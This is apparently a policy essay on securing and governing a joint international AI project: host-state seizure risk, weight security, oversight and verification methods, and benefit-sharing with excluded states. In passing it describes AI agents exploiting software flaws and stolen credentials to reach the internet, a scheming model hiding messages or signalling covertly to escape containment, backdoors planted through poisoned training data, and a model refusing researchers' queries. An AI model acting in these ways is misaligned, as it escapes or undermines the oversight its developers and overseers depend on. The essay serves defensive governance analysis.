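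On 3 March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its products from defence contracts. It used two statutes, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon's evidence was that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the company had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use.

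Two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one statute was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). That statute requires a hostile motive, and Anthropic had none. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, which it read as covering risks that involve no hostile motive. The vote was 2–1 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

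Immunities would not have prevented this, because no treaty is likely to make the Pentagon buy a product. The court's reasoning is more worrying for a joint project. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court accepted Claude's training as a risk because it could constrain military operations. Training a joint project's AI to refuse to help with a coup would create the same kind of constraint, and the host could cite it as a reason to exclude the project's models and use more obedient ones. The court also treated the Pentagon's failure to follow a mandatory procedure as harmless, so a treaty should provide that a restriction imposed without the required notice and hearing has no legal effect.

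The second case began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any other country or to any foreign national anywhere. In the letter, the department threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under American export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

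Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm. The company switched off both models for all customers that night. It believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the problem too minor to justify a recall.

The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two provisions that the letter relied on, one for emerging technologies essential to national security and one that lets the department tell a company that specific exports need a licence. The department has sent such private letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China, according to Just Security. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether offering access to a model counts as releasing it, since the department has said that potential access is not a release. Anthropic complied within hours,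 so these doubts did not affect the immediate result.

In late June the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press quotes the terms, which covered listed organisations and their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, a power that some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

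A similar letter to a joint project would shut out the foreign engineers, directors and inspectors meant to watch the United States. It would also stop the project from sending its newest weights to data centres abroad, so half of its chips might be left running older models. One remedy, suggested by Anthropic's response, is for the treaty to require the project to switch a model off for everyone whenever a host excludes foreigners from it. Otherwise the host could gain exclusive use of the model by sending a letter, or reopen access only to organisations it chose, as happened with Mythos 5 in late June.

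The third case concerned Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. The institute had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

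On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the reversal the next day. But NDTV Profit quotes him saying that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

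Washington had asked the companies for a favour, so Britain had no formal decision to challenge. The institute's access had always been voluntary. As a founding member of a joint project, Britain could have a treaty right to inspect, but it would still need a remedy that works faster than diplomacy. The treaty could require work on the most advanced models to stop if any founder's inspectors go without access for 48 hours.

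### Lessons from uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment has a similar problem, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Several governments have still shared ownership of enrichment plants. Urenco operates under the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed in 1970. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest. The three governments supervise it through a committee that decides unanimously.

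No host has seized a Urenco plant, but none has had much reason to. Each of the three partner countries has a plant on its own territory, so seizing it would add little to the host's capabilities and endanger the partnership. The partners were less successful at keeping the technology secret. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used the technology in its nuclear weapons programme. The partners later agreed to supply centrifuges to a French plant as "black boxes", which the operator could run without learning how to make them. An AI project would want the same arrangement for its weights. But France already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain by learning how the centrifuges were made.

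A second company, Eurodif, shows how a host state can deny a foreign shareholder the product it invested in without seizing anything. Eurodif was building a uranium enrichment plant in France when Iran acquired an indirect 10 per cent share in the company in 1975. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the project. After the revolution of 1979, Iran stopped its payments and asked for its money back. It later asked for the enriched uranium that went with its share, but France refused to deliver it. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991. Iran kept its shares but never received the uranium. A founder of an AI project could likewise end up with a claim on the profits but no access to the models.

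The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, kept for countries whose normal supply fails. Kazakhstan signed a host agreement in 2015 that protects the agency's property, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. The agency also needed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked.

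The IAEA's uranium reserve in Kazakhstan shows that a government will host a sensitive asset it does not own. It is weaker evidence that a host won't seize such an asset, because Kazakhstan would gain little by taking the uranium. The reserve holds enough to load a large reactor about once, nobody could use it in a bomb without further enrichment, and Kazakhstan already mines more uranium than any other country. A data centre holding the world's best AI would be far more valuable to its host.

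### When a seizure would pay

A government considering a seizure has to judge whether it could gain a decisive lead before the other members stopped it. Suppose that the whole project would need *W* more months of work to reach that lead. The host seizes a share *s* of the project's chips, and progress is proportional to the number of chips. The host then needs *W*/*s* months, and the seizure pays only if

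*W*/*s* < *R*,

where *R* is the number of months before the others can halt its work by cutting off chips, staff or keys.

Forethought's plan puts half of the compute in the United States, so *s* is ½. If AI progress is slow and the project has three years of work left, the host needs six years. If progress is fast and three months of work remain, the host needs six months.

A chip embargo leaves existing chips running. Without one, the host could keep adding chips. If its total doubled every year, it would need

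12 × log₂(1 + *W* ln 2 / 12*s*) months.

The table compares the two situations, and adds a third in which the host also commandeers private data centres.

| Chips available to the host | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half the project's chips, doubling every year | 28 months | 5 months |
| Half the project's chips, with no new supply | 72 months | 6 months |
| The same half plus an equal number from American companies, with no new supply | 36 months | 3 months |

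If chips stay useful for about four years, *R* is roughly 48 months for an embargo. With slow progress, the embargo lengthens the host's wait from 28 months to 72, which is longer than *R*, so the seizure fails. With fast progress, it adds less than a month. If the host can commandeer enough private chips, it finishes in 36 months even with slow progress, before the embargo has worn it down. This is a realistic danger, since Martinet and colleagues estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute.

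Foreign researchers could leave within weeks, but their departure would slow the host much only while people still do much of the research. Suppose half the staff leave. If people do all the research, progress halves, and work that would have taken the host six months takes twelve. If AI already does nine-tenths of the research, the departures add about nine days.

Licence keys for chips are the fastest way to stop a host state that seizes the project. If every chip needed a new licence each week, the other founders could stop the host within about a week by withholding licences, whether AI progress was fast or slow. The seizure would fail unless the host had already moved the weights to chips that needed no licence.

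The other members cannot respond until they notice the takeover. If the host secretly copied the weights and pretended to cooperate for two months, they would have only four of the six months left. Lawsuits would probably take too long. The California ruling on the Pentagon's designation came after 177 days, almost six months, and the appeals ruling took even longer. Even a dispute as short as the one over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted 18 days, would use up a tenth of the six months.

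The model may overstate the host's strength, because the other founders would keep their half of the chips. If they also had the weights, they could advance at the same pace, and neither side would gain a decisive lead unless the host found more chips elsewhere. The former partners would then be racing each other, which would leave both sides less time for safety.

A host would also compare a seizure with what it gains by cooperating. Suppose its leaders value complete control at 100, a failed seizure at 10 and their place in the joint project at 52, the proposed American percentage of the equity. If *p* is the chance of success, a seizure is worth attempting only if

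100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 52,

which means that *p* must exceed 47 per cent. If the project were worth only 30 to them, a 22 per cent chance would be enough. The large American share that allies might resent is therefore also a reason for the United States to stay. But a President who wanted unchecked power might value the shared project at 15, and would then gamble on a chance of about 6 per cent. These values are invented, but they show why generous terms deter an ordinary government much better than an aspiring dictator.

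### Making a seizure harder

Dispersing the chips more widely would slow the host down. In the fast case, if the United States seized a quarter of the project's chips instead of half, it would need 12 months instead of six to finish what the whole project could do in three, though private data centres could cancel much of that delay. Dispersal protects better against smaller hosts, since a country with one-sixteenth of the chips would need four years to do the same work. That is an argument for unlocking the best model only in a small member state, but such a state could not defend the site against a large one, and the United States might not join on those terms.

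Immunities are most useful against the milder measures, when a court still has time to act. They also give guards, officials and a contractor's employees a clear legal reason to refuse an order. But complete immunity would be dangerous too, because the police could not enter if the project's managers were planning a coup or had lost control of a model. Even Anthropic, while objecting to the June order, said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

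The treaty could resolve part of this conflict by letting the host stop the project but not take it over. The host could order the whole project to halt for a few days if it gave its reasons to every member. It would not be allowed to exclude only foreigners, redirect the chips to its own work or copy the weights. These limits would barely hinder a host acting in good faith against a rogue AI, and they would prevent any host from lawfully using the halt to gain the AI for itself.

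For retaliation, Forethought lists threats that allies could use to persuade the United States to join, and they could repeat them after a seizure. They could

- withhold chips and the machines that make them,
- supply China instead,
- forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects,
- close their markets to American AI products,
- in the extreme case, launch cyberattacks or strike data centres.

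Most of these countermeasures are too slow. Withholding the Dutch lithography machines needed to build chip factories would reduce the chip supply only after a long delay. The quickest embargo would have to include Taiwan, which is not among the proposed founders and relies on the United States for its defence. Losing export markets would hurt American companies, but a government that expected to dominate the world economy might accept the loss. Supplying China with chips would speed up the race that the project was meant to prevent. Attacks on data centres might work soon enough, but they would risk war with a nuclear power.

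The founders would have more influence if they acted before the seizure. They could deliver chips in small batches and stop as soon as the host restricted their inspectors. Small batches would slow the project and shrink its lead over outsiders, so the United States would probably resist them. Withholding deliveries also works only while the host still needs more chips, so the founders would need working chip licences before the project came within months of a decisive lead.

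## Keeping weights secret while letting overseers see inside

The founders need inspectors on site if they are to cut off chips when the host restricts inspectors' work, but each inspector is another way for secrets to leak. In April 2026 a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they gained access on the day Anthropic announced limited testing. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside evaluation contractor. They could use the model, but nobody has reported that they obtained its weights. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

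Excluding outsiders would close that route, but it would also remove people who might notice a rogue AI or a power grab. Suppose each member state with access to the weights has a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking them, through a spy, a careless employee or a hacked computer. With nine members and independent risks, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^9, or about 17 per cent, in a year and about 60 per cent over five years. Suppose also that each member's inspectors have a 30 per cent chance a year of spotting a hidden abuse.

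| Members with access | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that someone spots the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 6% | 66% |
| 6 | 11% | 88% |
| 9 | 17% | 96% |

On these invented figures, the second and third members add much oversight and little risk of a leak. The last three raise detection by another 8 points, but they add more risk than most projects would want to accept for that gain.

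In practice, some members pose more risk than others. One careless member with a 10 per cent risk and eight careful ones with 1 per cent each also produce a total risk of about 17 per cent. Excluding the careless member would cut the total to below 8 per cent, while excluding a careful one would hardly change it.

They are not independent either. Members that use the same security software share its flaws, so one flaw could expose all of them at once. Thieves also look for the weakest target, so a poorly defended member can attract attacks that would have failed elsewhere. And inspectors who trained together will tend to miss the same signs of abuse, which makes the right-hand column too optimistic.

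A project can reduce the danger more by limiting what each member can leak. For example, someone who learns only whether a model passed a test cannot leak its weights.

### How secure the weights are now

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades defences on five security levels by the attackers they should stop. Levels 1 and 2 cover basic good practice. The higher levels also require more independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

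| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; secure hardware that protects weights in use | 4 |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters | 8 |

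Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only link out carries 100 kilobytes a second, a thief using the entire link would need almost eight months to copy them. The same link could carry written answers to about 500 users at once. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to legitimate work.

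RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes what it might involve, assuming an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The project's network would have no connection to outside networks. The weights would be kept on that network in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building and running only tested and signed code. Any transfer above the enclave's outbound limit would have to be made on encrypted physical media.

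The demands on staff are just as strict. People with the most sensitive jobs would go through interviews and reference checks, accept intensive monitoring and face restrictions after leaving. Two of them would have to be in the protected areas at all times, and they would escort everyone else continuously.

Both sets of rules cause problems for a joint project. MacAskill wants to divide the project's compute between the United States and other founders, but Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under their transfer rule. If the escorts work for the project's managers, the escort rule would let those managers steer inspectors away from a problem. A joint project could instead draw each required pair from two countries, so that one person in the room already answers to another government.

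Today's developers are well short of this. In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the Mythos incident, puts them at roughly SL3 and notes that Anthropic has adopted some measures closer to SL4. Both are individual judgments, since no company has published an independent audit against the scale. If these estimates are right, the companies can probably resist criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

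More than 20 experts consulted by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, still ranked secure hardware for weights in use and a tamper-proof module to hold them among the ten most important tasks. Several of those researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from some of the recommendations. The task force behind the SL5 draft aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. A joint project that began before then would have to admit foreign inspectors while its defences against foreign spies were still weak.

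Inspectors could also leave with secrets in their heads. Nobody can memorise a trillion weights, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some methods for improving AI can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An inspector who looks at a training method may therefore be a greater risk than one who runs tests on the finished weights.

### Matching access to the question

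Overseers do not need unrestricted access to everything. For each kind of information, the project can identify what overseers are trying to find out and choose the least revealing way for them to learn it.

| What overseers need | What they are looking for | Least revealing access that works |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Dangerous abilities | Secure hardware that returns only the result |
| Logs of use | Leaders who use the AI to plan a power grab | Supervised queries, with some full records read on site |
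| Training records | Undeclared data or extra training | Proof that sampled steps match the record |
| Instructions to the model | A change in whom it obeys | One reading on site, then an automatic check for changes |
| Weights | A secret loyalty | A testing room on site |

In a supervised query, the overseer writes a question and the project's software runs it on the complete logs. For example, the overseer might ask how many requests the director's office sent last month to a model without safeguards. Normally the overseer would receive only a number, but a sudden rise would justify reading the requests themselves in a guarded room.

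Training records are too large to read in full, but overseers can check samples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a training run into small blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps of training. Secure hardware loads one block, confirms that its contents match fingerprints recorded during training, repeats the calculation and compares the results. If 1 per cent of the blocks were false, checking 300 at random would expose at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The method confirms only that the project did the training it recorded, so every block would pass even if the recorded data contained 250 documents designed to give the model a hidden loyalty.

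Instructions are easier to monitor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft cloud service that publishes which versions of the model, software and standing instructions its secure hardware may run. Changing one word of the instructions changes the digital fingerprint. But nobody can tell from the fingerprint whether the original instructions were acceptable, so somebody independent has to read them first.

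Even the most limited access that lets inspectors check the weights reveals quite a lot about them. In Anthropic's auditing experiment, auditors could not find the model's hidden aim just by exchanging messages with it. Inspectors looking for a secret loyalty therefore need a room at the site where they can run their own tools on the weights and follow up anything odd. They should take away an agreed report but no files.

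### An answer without the secret

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. They could confirm that a container held a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could reveal the warhead's design. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began developing an "information barrier" to prevent this. The detector sends its full reading to a sealed computer, which checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Inspectors see only a green or red light.

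The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If the host has rigged one of ten devices and the inspectors dismantle the nine they don't use, they have a 90 per cent chance of finding the rigged one. Engineers have demonstrated information barriers, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm a warhead.

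*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to AI. A developer wants to keep its weights secret, and an evaluator wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass.

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with secure hardware. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
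2. Each of them asks the machine for a signed fingerprint of its software and checks that this is the software they expected.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the encrypted questions and the code that scores the answers.
4. Each reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages, provided that the machine confirms that those passages use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
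5. When both have approved, the machine runs the test and releases the agreed result to one or both of them.
6. The machine shuts down and destroys the temporary key to its memory.

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a working trial on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, using a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and assessed the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate private test of the same model. This was a large advance on a 2024 trial, which used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five test items. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the slowdown from secure hardware.

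The trial fell short of the full design. Rewriting Google's private code so that the machine could check it would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. AVERI also relied on Google's service to sign and verify the machine's fingerprint. The design assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker will not conspire against the user. In the trial, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing.

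A joint project could fix this by letting each founder verify the machine with its own software, and by dismantling machines chosen at random, as with the warhead detectors. It would also need to make the method work across many chips, because the project's largest models would not fit on one.

A good test result is useful only if the project uses the model it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests comparing the fingerprint of the tested weights with fingerprints taken during training and use, and in 2025 estimated that this was one to four years from being ready. *Attestable Audits* (2025) would let users make a similar check before they send a request. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) instead produces a mathematical proof that some set of hidden weights achieved the claimed score, so nobody has to trust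 a chip maker. The proof still reveals the model's general architecture, and the method remains far too slow for the largest models.

Restricting the answers overseers receive greatly reduces what can leak. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits, about as much as one sentence of text, while a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion. A project could give test results to all nine founders but let only one joint team access the weights. If each founder then had a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of causing a leak and the team had a 2 per cent risk, the total would be about 3 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if all nine founders had access to the weights and each carried a 2 per cent risk. The founders would have to agree on who joined the team, and would probably want to rotate its members.

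### Isolation from the AI's side

A project also has to guard against the AI it is developing. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider, and most defences against spies also work against it. A slow outgoing link hinders both a thief and a model that tries to copy itself. Spies can pick up electrical signals from computers, and a model might deliberately vary those signals to send a message, so shielded cabinets would help against both. But the draft does not yet include measures specifically for rogue AI. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, though strong containment could allow time to find better solutions.

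The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents showed why isolation matters. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials to get further. The flaw would not have given them that access on a network with no internet connection.

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for such isolation. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they want developers to keep advanced models off external networks at first and place them under independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. They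 want developers to adopt strict standards immediately rather than wait for governments, but consider voluntary promises insufficient.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than a threat to human existence. The letter partly agrees about the cause, describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). Better engineering is a good reason to isolate models, whichever side is right about the larger danger. The harder objection is practical. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that security strong enough to contain AI reliably will take years, while AI itself is improving much faster. Today a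 test site can be disconnected but not protected against a state or a superhuman hacker.

The letter calls for both independent oversight and isolation, which can conflict. The SL5 draft requires the project to screen all incoming data, including test questions, because a malicious file could sabotage the model. If managers do the screening, they see the secret questions in advance. The overseer's own software could instead screen the questions inside secure hardware.

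Answers leaving the site are also a risk, because a scheming model could hide a message in a long reply to an inspector or try to persuade the inspector to help it. An information barrier that shows only a green or red light leaves almost no room for either, so it also helps contain the AI. Inspectors who need longer conversations should work in pairs and keep recordings.

Isolation would also prevent the founders from sending a shutdown command over the internet. Offline licences for chips suit an isolated site better, because someone can carry the requests out and the licences in by hand.

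### What secrecy could hide

Strict security reduces the number of people who know what the project is doing. Some of RAND's experts thought that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights. That would help prevent theft, but it would also make an illegal order easier to conceal. If each person who saw such an order had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be nearly 100 per cent with 300 witnesses, 64 per cent with 20 and 23 per cent with five.

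Security checks on staff could also give the host state control over who watches it. If SL5 needs help from national security agencies, the host's agencies may decide which foreigners can enter. A government planning a takeover could then reject the most capable inspectors one at a time, citing secret evidence. This would attract less attention than a general request like the one that kept models from the British institute. A panel drawn from several founders should decide who is cleared. The host could present evidence against an inspector but could not exclude anyone on its own.

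Models used only inside the project would be especially easy to hide. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds that companies keep for research, including versions without safeguards, versions with enhanced dangerous abilities and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone planning a coup would want a model like these and could easily claim it was for safety tests. The essay recommends that companies keep a complete inventory, but a dishonest manager could leave a model out.

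An overseer could check the inventory against the computing power in use. If a site has 100,000 chips running and the declared work accounts for 92,000, the project has to explain the other 8,000. This check doesn't require seeing any weights or training methods, but it might miss a hidden model small enough to fall within the count's normal error.

The treaty could also list facts that managers may never withhold from the overseer. These should include how many models exist, who can use them, whose instructions they follow, who has removed their safeguards and how much compute each one uses. These facts would be of little use to a thief. Managers could still keep the weights and training methods behind the barriers described above, but they should not have the final say on what is too dangerous to disclose. When they refuse a request, a second inspection team with full clearance could examine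 the material and decide whether to disclose it.

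## What excluded states are promised

The inspectors, keys and votes described so far belong to the project's members, so most countries would have none of them. In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, these countries would also have to give up training the most advanced models. He proposes compensating them, for reasons of fairness and self-interest.

People in a non-member state would face the same danger from a rogue AI as everyone else, but would have no vote on whether to take the risk. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They say, for example, that new inventions draw on knowledge and labour from all over the world, and that a person's place of birth shouldn't decide so much about their life. They would let inventors earn more than others, but not keep all the benefits.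 They also mention exposure to risk as a ground for the claim. Compensation for that risk can't wait until the harm occurs, because the victims of an AI catastrophe might all be dead.

The self-interested reason to promise excluded states a share of the benefits is to weaken their motive to race the project, steal from it or attack it. Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), discusses rewards, defences and threats of retaliation as ways to prevent attacks on AGI development. Rewards may be especially useful against sabotage and cyberattacks, because it is hard to threaten an attacker nobody can identify. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, apply similar reasoning to racing, since a country that shares in the gains has less to fear from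 coming second. But they warn that sharing the technology itself could bring a lagging country close enough to the lead that it starts racing.

### The offer to states in good standing

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above the project's limit without permission, and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggressive acts against members. It then receives

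- part of the profits, through the 10 per cent of equity reserved for such states,
- the right to buy access to models that the project chooses to offer,
- the right to trade in products developed by AI,
- a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty,
- a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, which the draft does not define.

A state that loses its good standing loses all of this and is shut out of AI-related trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a similar scheme in which states can be certified only if they restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This penalty would grow as AI spread. If AI designed most medicines and machines, a ban on AI-related trade would cover most trade, and it would hurt people who had no influence over their government's decision.

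The offer is less generous than it looks, because only the equity and the resources are clearly new. Most countries can already buy AI services and products, and the UN Charter already forbids states from using force against one another's territory. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then ease the restrictions in return for concessions. The draft also lists the right to buy leading AI chips as a benefit for members only, so a non-member could lose the access it has now even if it obeyed every rule.

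Members decide by a two-thirds vote which countries are in good standing, and the draft's wording might allow the United States to carry that vote alone. The draft provides no hearing or appeal and does not define an aggressive act, so a country could lose its income, its AI services and much of its trade at once over a diplomatic quarrel. An independent tribunal should make this judgement and be able to impose smaller penalties for smaller breaches.

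### What the equity would pay

Half of the reserved equity is shared equally and half by population. If the project distributes a profit of *P* among *N* states with a total population of *T*, a state with *n* people receives

0.05*P*/*N* + 0.05*P* × *n*/*T*.

If the profit is $1 trillion a year and 180 states with a combined 6 billion people are in good standing, each state gets about $278 million from the half that is split equally, plus $8.33 for every inhabitant. The table compares this with two simpler ways of dividing the same $100 billion.

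| Rule | State of 100 million people | State of 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Half by country, half by population | $1.1 billion, or $11 a head | $286 million, or $286 a head |
| All by population | $1.7 billion, or $17 a head | $17 million, or $17 a head |
| All by country | $556 million, or $6 a head | $556 million, or $556 a head |

This is very little for the larger state. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, according to World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, and $11 would support someone at that level for less than four days. The project would need profits of about $99 trillion, not far below the world's current annual output, to pay everyone in the larger state $3 a day for a year. The American share of the $1 trillion would be roughly $1,500 a head, although the United States, unlike the outsiders, would have paid for its equity.

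The payment also looks small as compensation for risk. Suppose the project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and value each life at only $100,000, far less than rich governments use when they set safety rules. Each person should then receive $100, about nine years of payments at $11 a year.

The formula also does little to discourage a race. The countries most able to build a rival project tend to be large, and large countries get the least per head. A state of 1.4 billion people would receive about $12 billion a year, roughly 1 per cent of the cost of the trillion-dollar training run that MacAskill expects. Paying capable rivals more would fix this, but it would also reward any country that started an AI programme to be paid to stop.

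The best formula depends on the reason for paying. If everyone bears the same risk, everyone should get the same amount, which favours dividing the money by population. If the aim is to relieve poverty, the project could give the whole $100 billion to the roughly 800 million people living on less than $3 a day, who would get about $125 each. Letting individuals buy shares, as Bostrom proposes, would do little for them because they have almost nothing to invest.

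All these sums assume that the project has a profit to distribute. It might spend its income on ever larger training runs for years, or sell services to its members so cheaply that little profit remained. The project would find it harder to avoid paying a share of revenue or a guaranteed minimum.

Access to the models could be worth more than the cash, but only to people who can afford it and get online. In early 2025, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues. MacAskill promises "cheap" access in his summary, but only the ability to buy it in his treaty text. A price rule like Intelsat's would help. Because Intelsat had rules against price discrimination, poor countries also paid less when competition lowered its prices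 in rich countries, according to Forethought's study.

Markets might spread the benefits of AI without deliberate sharing. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes these two routes, and Dennis and colleagues accept that the market could be enough. But AI prices have fallen in a market with several competing suppliers, and a consolidated project would remove most of that competition.

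### Nuclear weapons and windfall profits

The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It allows only the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to have them. The other parties promise not to acquire any. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a similar treaty for AI and how governments could reward countries for taking part.

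People disagree about how well the nuclear bargain has worked. Only four countries besides the five recognised nuclear powers have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled its own before joining the treaty. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the five recognised powers still have their weapons more than half a century later. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. Dennis and colleagues describe the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states as increasingly contentious.

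The states without nuclear weapons gave up some of their bargaining power in 1995, when the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. The treaty had originally run for 25 years. As part of the settlement, the members agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, but that ban is still not in force. Excluded states should therefore accept a training ban only for a fixed period, so that the project has to keep earning their consent.

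Ukraine's experience shows that promises to respect sovereignty can be broken. In 1994 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Outsiders would have to give up more under an AI bargain than under the nuclear one. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still build its own reactors. Under MacAskill's plan, non-members could train smaller models, but would depend on the project for a technology that might soon do most of the world's work.

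A company could also make its own promise. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits. Such a promise costs little while huge profits are unlikely, so companies may be more willing to make it early.

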